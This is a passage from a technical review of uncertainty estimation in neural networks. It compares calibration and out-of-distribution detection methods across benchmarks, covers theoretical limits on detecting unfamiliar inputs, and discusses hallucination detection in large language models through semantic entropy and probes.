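| Standard network | 0.057 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.149 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.141 |
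| Dropout sampling | 0.021 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.116 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.069 / 0.292 | 0.034 / 0.123 | 0.052 / 0.136 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 / 0.187 | – | 0.254 / 0.254 |
| Variational, last layer only | 0.058 / 0.275 | 0.065 / 0.148 | 0.066 / 0.162 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble on the easier copies and much worse on the harder ones. If a network is overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.180 means that its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 18 percentage points. Checking calibration only on clean photographs would not have revealed this problem. The ensemble's ECE also grew as the corruption got stronger, but more slowly, and on ImageNet it stayed below 0.053 for three quarters of the copies.

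On ImageNet, dropout sampling had a much lower ECE than the standard network but a worse median Brier score (0.754 against 0.733), so ECE is not enough by itself. The ensemble did best on both measures, with a median Brier score of 0.667.

An ensemble of ten networks has more weights than a single network, so the researchers also doubled the number of filters in the standard and dropout networks. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated. This is consistent with the results of Abe and colleagues, who deliberately picked a wider network whose Brier score matched the ensemble's. Ensembles kept improving up to 50 members, but five members gave most of the gain.

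For text, the researchers trained a small recurrent network on 10 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, then gave it posts on the other 10. Only the ensemble's predictions had consistently higher entropy on the new topics than on the familiar ones. The two last-layer methods did worse than the standard network and made more confident errors.

The advertising task was to predict clicks from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, with 37 million examples. To imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, the researchers replaced category values at random, using a higher probability of replacement for a stronger shift. Temperature scaling gave worse ECE and Brier scores than no calibration (the median Brier score was 0.391 against 0.385). The ensemble had the best Brier score until the probability of replacement passed about 60%, after which dropout did better. The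 ensemble's ECE was no better than the standard network's, so its advantage on images does not carry over to every kind of data or every measure.

Rankings on easy data were misleading too. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, variational inference was clearly the best method under strong shift, though it was the least accurate on ordinary digits. But it failed on the advertising data, and the researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet. No method did well on the DNA task with known and unknown bacteria, where even the best was right less than 65% of the time on predictions made with at least 90% confidence.

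### Can distance from the data reveal errors?

The 2019 test came before most distance-aware methods. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) tested several of them under gradual shift, along with other methods that need only one pass through the network. Most of these methods output a distance or a density instead of a probability, so ECE doesn't apply to them. The researchers measured how well each signal ranked wrong answers above right ones, which is the AUROC for errors, although they call it calibration.

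Some networks were trained to classify images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested on images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Others were trained to label every pixel of a street scene as road, building, sky and so on. One set of street scenes had the same 15 corruptions. The other came from a driving simulator, in which the sun sank from directly overhead to just below the horizon and rain grew heavier in four steps.

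| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Street scenes, corrupted | Simulated dusk and rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network (entropy) | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

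MIR prevents feature collapse by training the network to reconstruct its input from its features. Like DDU, it uses the density of those features as its uncertainty signal. MIR did worse than plain entropy on three of the four tests. DDU did worse on all four, and in the simulator it did worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues say that only SNGP consistently beat a standard network, although it did slightly worse than one in the simulator.

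Their explanation is that features carry a lot of information unrelated to whether the answer is right. At dusk, for example, a whole street may look unfamiliar, including the parts the network labels correctly. SNGP avoids some of this problem because its uncertainty comes from its class probabilities.

The test is rather harsh on DDU, which is designed to use density to detect unfamiliar inputs and softmax entropy to detect ambiguous ones. The 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues used the entropy to test DDU on selective prediction, and DDU did slightly better than a standard network. The failure therefore comes from using density to detect errors, and a system that uses DDU should keep the two signals separate.

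Distance-aware methods should at least be good at detecting OOD inputs. Postels and colleagues describe them as competitive at this, but their figures are mixed:

| Training data, then OOD data | Ensemble | SNGP | DDU | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then house numbers | 0.937 | 0.925 | 0.663 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | 0.758 | 0.861 | 0.638 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100, then house numbers | 0.741 | 0.795 | 0.809 | 0.978 |

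The last column shows results for a method that first trains the network to tell individual images apart and then measures feature density. It did best on all three pairs, but the first stage takes a lot of compute. DDU's AUROC of 0.663 for house numbers is far below the 0.979 reported in its own paper. The two teams used different networks and training settings, and the size of the gap suggests that DDU is sensitive to those choices.

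The researchers tested whether distance awareness explains why these methods work by training networks on digits, varying the strength of each constraint, and then rotating the test digits by up to 180 degrees. If it did, stronger distance constraints should have improved the results. Only MIR, which doesn't constrain distances, improved clearly as its constraint got stronger. This fits the earlier finding that most of SNGP's gain on images came from its output layer rather than from spectral normalization.

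A simple baseline has also been hard to beat in other comparisons. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods for detecting a classifier's failures in 2023, and plain softmax confidence was the best overall.

### The 2026 benchmark

Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods in 2026, most of them on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with three runs each. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer residual network for 20 epochs. They ranked inputs by total uncertainty for selective prediction and by epistemic uncertainty for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

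As in the 2023 comparison, the standard network was hard to beat at selective prediction. An ensemble of ten was only 0.8 percentage points more accurate, averaged over all rejection rates. The ensemble had a larger lead on far-OOD images but almost none on near-OOD ones (an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.777).

The best detectors of OOD images used credal sets. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the model treats as plausible, without assigning each one a probability. One method, the credal wrapper, takes the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives to each class, and includes every distribution within those limits. It measures epistemic uncertainty as the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest.

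Suppose one network gives a photograph a 60% chance of being a dog and another gives it 90%. The credal set contains every probability from 60% to 90%. The entropy is 0.97 bits at 60% and 0.47 bits at 90%, and the difference, 0.50 bits, is the epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information for the same two networks is only 0.09 bits. Detection depends only on how a measure ranks the inputs, so a larger value doesn't by itself make a measure better.

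The credal wrapper reused the ensemble's ten trained networks, so differences in training don't affect the comparison. It raised the AUROC from 0.783 to 0.800 on near-OOD images and from 0.820 to 0.828 on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, the gain on far-OOD images was larger, from 0.928 to 0.952. But the wrapper did slightly worse than the plain ensemble at selective prediction on ImageNet. A team that already has an ensemble can therefore use the wrapper to detect novel inputs better without more training, but should keep using the averaged prediction to catch errors.

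Credal sets don't guarantee good results. A less compute-intensive version, which builds its set around a single network, had the lowest score on ImageNet selective prediction (0.860). Evidential methods were also among the worst. The original evidential network did worse than the standard network on all three ImageNet tests. A posterior network, which derives its evidence from the density of features, had an AUROC of 0.547 on near-OOD images, barely better than guessing. These results agree with the theoretical criticism of evidential methods.

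Methods meant to improve calibration also had uneven effects. Label smoothing, which trains the network on slightly softened labels, lowered the ImageNet selective-prediction score from 0.927 to 0.905 and left OOD detection unchanged. On CIFAR-10 it made all three results worse, with near-OOD detection falling from 0.872 to 0.767. This supports Cattelan and Silva's suspicion that softened labels worsen a network's ranking of its own errors.

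The benchmark may understate what an ensemble can do. Its ImageNet ensemble members all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning. Separately pretrained members might disagree more on unfamiliar images, as they did in the reward-model experiments.

The near and far categories are also rough. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.717 on one near-OOD dataset and 0.849 on the other, which made the second easier than either far-OOD dataset (0.825 and 0.815). A method's near-OOD ranking can therefore depend on which datasets are averaged.

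The image tests update the evidence on OOD detection, but they include no corrupted versions of familiar classes and don't measure calibration under shift. The studies from 2019 and 2022 are still the main evidence here on gradual shift.

One small experiment in the same paper tested gradual change. A random forest of ten trees predicted whether each loan application in a simulated stream would be approved, then learned from it. The applicants changed from people over 40 with high salaries to younger people with lower ones, while the approval rule stayed the same. When the change was abrupt, epistemic uncertainty rose briefly and then fell as the forest learned about the new group. Epistemic uncertainty hardly changed when the shift was spread over 1,000 applications, probably because the forest learned about the new applicants as fast as they arrived. An alarm triggered by a jump in uncertainty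 could therefore miss a gradual change in the applicants.

### Why the best measure depends on the task

The credal wrapper and the ensemble used the same networks, but their rankings varied by task. Hofman and colleagues had explained in 2025 why this can happen. They proved that selective prediction works best when inputs are kept in order of expected loss, lowest first.

Suppose three inputs have expected losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. If the model selects them one at a time in that order, its average loss is 0.1 with one input, 0.15 with two and 0.3 with all three. The mean of these averages is 0.18. In the reverse order, the averages are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and their mean is 0.43. The first input selected counts toward every average, so it should be the one with the lowest expected loss.

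Total uncertainty is the model's own estimate of its expected loss, and it depends on which loss one has in mind. Consider two predictions:

| Prediction | Chance that the top answer is wrong | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A: 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| B: 60%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.40 | 1.77 bits |

If the goal is to avoid wrong answers, the model should reject A first. A model that used entropy would reject B first, which is right only if the goal is a good log score. The researchers confirmed the effect with a random forest that classified types of forest cover, and it was strongest when the goal was a low error rate. On the image datasets in the 2026 benchmark, the choice of uncertainty measure made little difference to selective prediction.

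The choice of uncertainty measure matters much more for OOD detection, so a ranking of methods partly reflects the measure used with each one. An epistemic measure based on error rate depends only on whether the candidate models agree on the top class. If five networks all classify an airplane as a dog, with confidence between 40% and 99%, this measure is zero, while mutual information is above zero because their confidences differ. In the 2025 experiments, an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.860 using mutual information and 0.762 using the measure based on error rate. In the 2026 benchmark, switching SNGP from mutual information to the measure based on error rate lowered its AUROC on one near-OOD dataset from 0.822 to 0.520.

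The proof requires that the model's uncertainty reflect its expected loss, and Hofman and colleagues warn that a poor approximation of the posterior will make the ranking less reliable. Corruption can have this effect. A network that is equally sure of its right and wrong answers on foggy images won't rank them well, whichever loss it uses. Hofman and colleagues also caution that mutual information may do best only on the kinds of unfamiliarity in their datasets.

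### A test on time series

In *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026) used uncertainty to choose which of 17 small networks to reuse for forecasting a new dataset. Each network had been trained on one kind of recording, such as sound, human motion, the torque of a machine or the temperature of an electrical transformer. The seven new datasets included weather, electricity use, muscle signals and torque under other operating conditions.

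Each network is Bayesian, so its internal features vary when the system draws new weights. The system measures this variation on the new data and divides it by the variation on the network's own training data. Suppose one network's variation rises from 0.2 on its training data to 0.3 on the new data, and another's rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The ratios are 1.5 and 1.2, so the new data are more familiar relative to the second network's training data, even though its raw uncertainty is higher. Without needing labels, the system keeps the networks with the lowest ratios and gives more weight to those with lower ratios.

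The alternative was to pick networks whose training data had similar summary statistics to the new data, such as the mean and spread. The two methods led to similar forecast errors, but selection by uncertainty gave better-calibrated forecasts:

| Result, averaged over seven datasets | Selection by data distance | Selection by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.086 | 0.072 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.907 | 0.836 |
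| Coverage of 90% intervals | 82.3% | 89.0% |

Toure and colleagues also compared the mean squared error of their low-rank Bayesian networks (0.390) with that of ensembles of five (0.396), dropout (0.389) and ordinary variational inference (0.443). Their networks needed 93% fewer parameters than the ensembles. These results are encouraging for compact Bayesian methods, which have done less well on images.

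However, the system trained its final forecasting layers on labeled examples from each new dataset. The results therefore show that uncertainty can help choose a model for a new domain once labeled data from that domain are available, but not that the forecasts would stay calibrated if the data shifted and there were no new labels.

### The families side by side

The next table combines results from three of these studies. The selective prediction and OOD detection columns show ImageNet results from Hofman and colleagues. The ECE column shows the upper quartile over corrupted ImageNet images from Ovadia and colleagues, and the errors column shows the AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from Postels and colleagues. Lower is better for ECE, and higher is better in the other columns. A dash means the study did not report a result for that method.

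| Family | Unshifted: selective prediction | Gradual shift: ECE | Gradual shift: errors | Near OOD | Far OOD | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.927 | 0.164 | 0.762 | 0.777 | 0.779 | About 3 hours of training on ImageNet, one pass |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.129 | – | 0.788 | 0.803 | As standard, plus a fit on held-out data |
| Dropout sampling | 0.921 | 0.109 | 0.818 | 0.773 | 0.780 | One network, 10 to 128 passes |
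| Variational inference | 0.930 | – | – | 0.748 | 0.778 | Twice the storage, 100 passes |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | – | – | 0.785 | 0.821 | As standard, plus a fit after training |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.053 | 0.824 | 0.783 | 0.820 | About 25 hours of training, ten passes |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | – | – | 0.800 | 0.828 | Same ten networks as the ensemble |
| SNGP | 0.892 | – | 0.788 | 0.752 | 0.767 | About twice the training time, one pass |
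| DDU | 0.928 | – | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.798 | About twice the training time, one pass |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | – | – | 0.735 | 0.743 | One network, one pass |

The studies used different networks and training settings, so only figures in the same column are comparable. None of the three studies tested noise contrastive priors or epinets.

Hofman and colleagues recommend ensembles for good results on every task, and DDU when training several networks would take too much compute. The first recommendation fits the rest of the evidence, including the results on corrupted images. The second needs a qualification, because DDU detected near-OOD images much worse than a standard network did (0.681 against 0.777). A test on small images would not have revealed this problem, because DDU did better than the standard network on CIFAR-10 (0.899 against 0.872). If a system is likely to receive unfamiliar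 inputs that closely resemble its known classes, temperature scaling or a Laplace approximation looks like a safer choice among the methods that need less compute, although both reduced the selective-prediction score on unshifted data.

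## What can such signals not detect in principle?

Better training or a larger ensemble might fix some of the failures described so far, but other failures may come from what the signals measure. Li and colleagues argue that the usual signals measure the wrong quantity for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate even if some classes never appear. Jiménez and colleagues argue that disagreement between models does not reveal any error the models share.

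### Unsure about the class, or about the input?

A classifier's uncertainty reflects doubt about which known class an input belongs to, and feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. Neither measures the probability that the input comes from a different distribution. Li and colleagues argue that changing the scoring rule cannot fix this, because training does not require a classifier to learn what separates its own classes from everything else.

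Researchers trained a residual network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), on which it reached 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, an example of feature collapse. They scored each picture by its Mahalanobis distance, the distance from its features to the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features normally vary in each direction. The AUROC for detecting dogs was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

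A network's confidence can be a misleading sign of whether an input resembles its training data. A small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, so a network is rightly unsure about them even though they are in-distribution. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to separate these photographs from out-of-distribution ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

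They also tested 14 ImageNet networks on three collections of OOD images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the networks accepted over 60% of the OOD images with each of four logit-based scores.

Li and colleagues trained a linear detector on labeled examples of both familiar and OOD images to test whether the features contained enough information to tell them apart. Although ordinary detectors never get labeled OOD examples, even this detector failed on some images from the harder collections. They call the remaining error irreducible, but that seems too strong because the detector was linear and used only the last internal layer. A more flexible detector, or one that used earlier layers, might do better.

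Which features help detection also depends on the unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers used the out-of-distribution (OOD) images to choose which feature directions to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of OOD images made detection worse on others.

### Would a model of the inputs help?

If doubt about the label is the wrong quantity, a natural remedy is to estimate how probable the input itself is. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, propose combining the two in the joint distribution of input and label:

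p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

A picture of an airplane that a classifier confidently labels "dog" has a high p(y | x), but its p(x) should be low.

Aldomà and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested it on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers. They then removed the images with the highest uncertainty under each score and measured accuracy on the rest. Mutual information did worst, while the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and plain softmax confidence did better. Multiplying the confidence by the true input density improved the results substantially. The true density is unknown in practice, so the experiment shows only how much knowing it would help. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that it is often too difficult to estimate accurately for images or text.

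The mutual information that measures disagreement in an ensemble of M networks cannot exceed log₂ M bits, or about 2.3 bits for five networks. Once it reaches this limit, a stronger distribution shift cannot raise it. The limit matters only when the members confidently predict different classes.

Even a perfect estimate of the density of familiar inputs would not determine whether an input is OOD. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution centered on 2, both with variance 1. The familiar density is the same at −2 and 2, so a detector that uses only that density has to treat them alike. But if half of all inputs are unfamiliar, an input of 2 has an 88% chance of being unfamiliar, compared with 0.2% for −2. Telling them apart requires an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

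### When is detection learnable?

Suppose the unfamiliar inputs in this example might be centered on either 2 or −2. A detector that treats larger values as more suspicious has an AUROC of 0.92 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. One that treats values farther from 0 as more suspicious has an AUROC of 0.86 in both. No single ranking of inputs is best in both cases, and it is impossible to tell from the training data which case will arise.

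In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when an algorithm that sees only in-distribution examples can approach the best available detector as the examples accumulate. The algorithm must do this for every pairing of familiar and unfamiliar data in a given family. They proved that this is impossible if the family contains all possible pairings.

One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data. Suppose a certain kind of image makes up 30% of the familiar data and 60% of the unfamiliar data. A detector should accept these images only if less than a third of all inputs are unfamiliar, but the training data contain no information about that share. AUROC does not depend on the share, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for it.

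Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible images in the CIFAR-10 format has about 7,400 digits.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result. It shows that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and there is no fixed limit on how many examples the algorithm may collect before stopping. But detection becomes learnable if a gap wider than some known distance τ separates the two kinds of input.

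The algorithm for this case accepts every input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because they all lie farther away. It rejects some familiar inputs, but fewer as the training examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection is learnable without a gap if the familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap and at least one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

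The algorithm can need an enormous number of examples. Dividing each side of a box into ten parts gives 10 cells in one dimension and 10 billion in ten, and the algorithm may need an example in nearly every cell. The gap also has to exist in the space the detector uses. Cats and dogs look different in photographs, but there was almost no gap between them in the three-class network's features.

These theorems concern guarantees for whole families of data, so a particular detector may still work on the inputs a particular system receives. They help explain why methods do better on far-OOD images, where a gap between in-distribution and OOD data is plausible. Fang and colleagues suspect that the two overlap in some near-OOD tasks, and leave open when near-OOD detection is feasible.

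### Certainty that grows with the data

Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to fall as data accumulate. Li and colleagues point out that this makes it a poor signal of novelty. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, the posterior of a classifier with a fixed number of weights can shrink to a single setting of those weights. That setting gives one prediction for an airplane, perhaps "dog" with 99% probability, so no epistemic uncertainty remains even though the training data contain no airplanes.

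More training data can make a Bayesian last layer worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. In one experiment, a residual network trained on ImageNet supplied the features, and a linear layer on top learned to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. A Laplace approximation gave the posterior over that layer's weights. As the researchers added training data, the posterior contracted and detection performance fell toward that of an ordinary layer with a single set of weights, but not below it.

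How far this argument extends depends on the model. Suppose y = θx plus noise of variance 1, the prior for θ is Normal(0, 1), and all the observations are at x = 1. After n observations, the variance of the predicted mean at x = 10 is

100 / (n + 1)

After one observation at x = 1, the linear model's variance at x = 10 is 50. With more observations at x = 1, it falls to 1 after 99 and 0.01 after 9,999, because the model assumes that one slope applies everywhere. A Gaussian process with a radial-basis kernel does not make this assumption, so its variance at x = 10 stays at 1.

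Contraction is therefore a problem for models with few free directions relative to their data, such as the linear layer in the experiment. Large networks have many weights that the training data never constrain. In Fellaji and Pennerath's experiments with a lot of training data, small networks failed to detect house numbers, consistent with this argument, but large networks detected them well. Li and colleagues' broader claim that ensembles and Bayesian methods get worse with more data does not always hold.

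### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement between models also misses bias, which is the gap between a method's average prediction and the truth.

Jiménez and colleagues show that networks which estimate their own noise report this gap as randomness. Suppose the true value at some input is f, the noise has variance σ², and the network predicts m. The noise averages zero, so

average of (y − m)² = σ² + (f − m)²

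The network also outputs a variance v, and the log score penalizes it by

(average of (y − m)²) / (2v) + (ln v) / 2

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v equal to the average squared error. The best variance to report is therefore

v = σ² + (f − m)²

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the bias is 0.5, the variance v is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, a standard deviation of 0.51. If every ensemble member has the same bias, their disagreement is zero and the standard split attributes all 0.26 to noise. An engineer would conclude that nothing could improve the prediction, even though a better model could remove almost all of the error.

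The total is still correct, since new observations differ from the prediction by about 0.51, so it does not mislead someone who only needs to know how wrong the prediction might be. This holds only where the network had labels from which to learn v.

Jiménez and colleagues tested this on a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and is simple but noisy on the right. An ensemble of ten models failed to fit the oscillations. On the left, it overestimated the noise and reported little epistemic uncertainty.

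Ensembles also miss part of the variance because all the members learn from the same dataset. Their disagreement doesn't show how the predictions would change if the engineer had collected different data. To measure the full variation, the researchers drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. They then compared this variation with the epistemic variance that each method reported. The figures in the table are averages over test points.

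| Method | Variance, 100 examples | Variance, 500 examples | Bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full variation (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.129 |
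| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.115 |

With 100 examples, the deep ensemble reported about a sixth of the full variance. With 500, its members had a spread of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004), less than its bias of 0.100. Resampling the data did not help, though it should have captured some of the missing variation.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. This recommendation fits the ensembles but not the last two rows, where the reported variance was far too high. They attribute high values from Bayesian methods to those methods failing to learn the curve from little data.

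Methods that predict a model's loss directly are less vulnerable to bias because they train a second model to predict the first one's errors on held-out examples, and those errors include the bias. But the second model also needs labeled examples, so it learns nothing about kinds of input missing from the held-out set.

### Decisions that involve several cases

Even a correct probability for each separate input can be too little information for a good decision. Suppose a shop has to label 100 copies of the rabbit-or-duck drawing, each to match the label a different customer would give, and can first pay one person to label the drawing. If the drawing is ambiguous, the shop will get about half the copies right with or without that person's label. If the drawing is clear but the model has not learned which animal it shows, that one label gives the shop the right answer for all 100. The model's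 probability for a single copy is 0.5 in both cases, so the shop cannot use it to decide whether to pay for the label.

Osband and colleagues proved this more generally. For some decision problems, a model can have a low log loss on single inputs and still lead to choices no better than random guessing. If its log loss on joint predictions (probabilities for several labels at once) is low, choices based on it are close to optimal in any decision problem. These joint predictions differ from the joint distribution that Aldomà and colleagues propose, which pairs one input with its own label.

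The result is a good reason to judge models that guide exploration or data collection on their joint predictions. But it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because measuring the joint loss requires labels for those inputs. And if all the candidate models label an airplane "dog", their joint predictions are also confidently wrong.

### How far do the replies reach?

One reply to the argument that these signals answer the wrong question is that most systems need to catch wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues agree that performing well under covariate shift is often a better goal than flagging the shift.

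Some of their evidence looks less damaging from this point of view. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on a similar dataset of sentences from image captions. At the usual threshold, it accepted about 95% of the new examples, which they counted as a detection failure. But the new dataset poses the same task, so many of the accepted answers may have been right.

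This reply works for covariate shift but not for semantic shift, where the classifier gets every input from an unknown class wrong. How much this matters depends on how common such inputs are. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of familiar inputs wrong. If 1% of all inputs belong to unknown classes, about 83% of its errors are on familiar inputs, and an ordinary error detector has a chance of catching most of them. If 20% belong to unknown classes, about 83% of its errors are on inputs from those classes.

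Broad pretraining is a more direct remedy, because a network trained on many kinds of objects learns features that separate more of them. Li and colleagues found that, on the hardest of the three OOD collections, a small residual network trained only on ImageNet accepted 83% of OOD images with softmax confidence as the score. The largest pretrained network they tested accepted 56% with the same score and 45% with the largest logit. The linear detector trained on that network's features still had an error (1 − AUROC) of over 5%.

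Some of the gains from pretraining may overstate its value for detecting truly new inputs. In a comparison of 54 networks, detection improved sharply for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that contains the classes used as OOD examples. The networks had already seen these classes, even though the final training stage left them out. Such pretraining still helps a system whose unfamiliar inputs are ordinary objects outside its task, but the result is much weaker evidence that it would help detect a new kind of medical scan that is also missing from the pretraining data.

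Designers can also train for the kinds of shift they expect, using outlier exposure or an extra class. The learnability results support this, since narrowing the range of possible unfamiliar data can make an impossible problem solvable. A hospital about to buy a new scanner can collect images from it in advance. But the unfamiliar inputs a self-driving car meets are different each time, as Li and colleagues note, so past examples may not resemble the next one.

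## Do these methods carry over to large language models?

Most of the networks discussed so far had a training set that researchers could inspect and a short list of possible answers. Large language models learn from vast collections of text, most of which their developers don't disclose, and they answer in free text. Someone who asks a question usually can't tell whether the training data contained the answer, something similar or nothing relevant. Distance from the training data is therefore hard to define and even harder to test.

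A model's stated knowledge cutoff only partly shows where it lacks data. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted them by the month each fact became public, and looked for the month when a model's accuracy settles at a lower level. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, but the model's accuracy didn't reach the lower level until June. The month also depended on the subject, and was May for questions about market prices and July for questions about economic policy.

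Another approach is to look at how often a fact appears in the training text. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it needs to have seen that birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that after pretraining, the first stage of training, a calibrated model will get such facts wrong at a rate of at least roughly the share of them that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, we should expect errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how likely the next observation is to be new from the share of observations seen exactly once.

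Researchers can also make up concepts that no training text could have covered. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behavior on invented concepts reliably predicts its behavior on rare real ones.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, softmax gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.

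The first stage of training, called pretraining, minimizes the log score on existing text, which favors calibrated probabilities. To explain this, Kalai and colleagues imagine taking all the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiplying those probabilities by a constant, and rescaling everything to add up to 1. If this lowers the log score, the model could still be improved easily. When the log score is at a minimum, no such change can lower it, so the total probability of those texts matches how often they occur.

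Later stages of training reward answers that people prefer or that a checker marks as correct, so this argument no longer applies. OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Xie and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can also worsen calibration.

In free text, an answer's probability also depends on its length and wording. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens has a probability of 0.73 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12, although the model's confidence in both may be the same. Averaging the log-probabilities per token removes the effect of length, but it doesn't account for probability being split among different wordings of the same answer.

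### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning instead of wording. The method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question from the same model, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model judges this.
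3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over groups. If the probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the ten answers.

Suppose a model gives these answers to two questions:

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital is Paris" (3) | 1.57 bits | 0 bits |
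| What does the drug sotorasib target? | "KRAS G12C" (6), "KRAS G12D" (4) | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |

If we compare the answers by their wording, the model looks less sure about France than about the drug. Grouping them by meaning correctly reverses the order, because G12C and G12D are different mutations and only G12C is correct.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from 2023 and five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true gave 0.698.

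Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. When asked about the launch of a television service, one model generated "in 1998" in some answers and "on 1 October 1998" in others. The method counted these as different meanings and therefore flagged a correct answer.

Semantic entropy measures the total uncertainty of a single model, so it doesn't separate noise from ignorance. A question with one right answer has little noise, so a wide spread of answers usually means that the model lacks the fact. But a request to name any French city would also produce high entropy. More seriously, if the training text repeats a misconception, all ten answers may agree on it, and the entropy is then zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address such errors, which ensembles also miss when their members share a bias.

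### Probes on internal states

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them adds more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate to reduce the computation needed for semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) replaces the sampling with a probe, a simple formula that predicts semantic entropy from the numbers in a model's hidden layers.

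Other probes learn from answers already marked right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the last hidden layer. Its average AUROC was 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions, which is a serious weakness.

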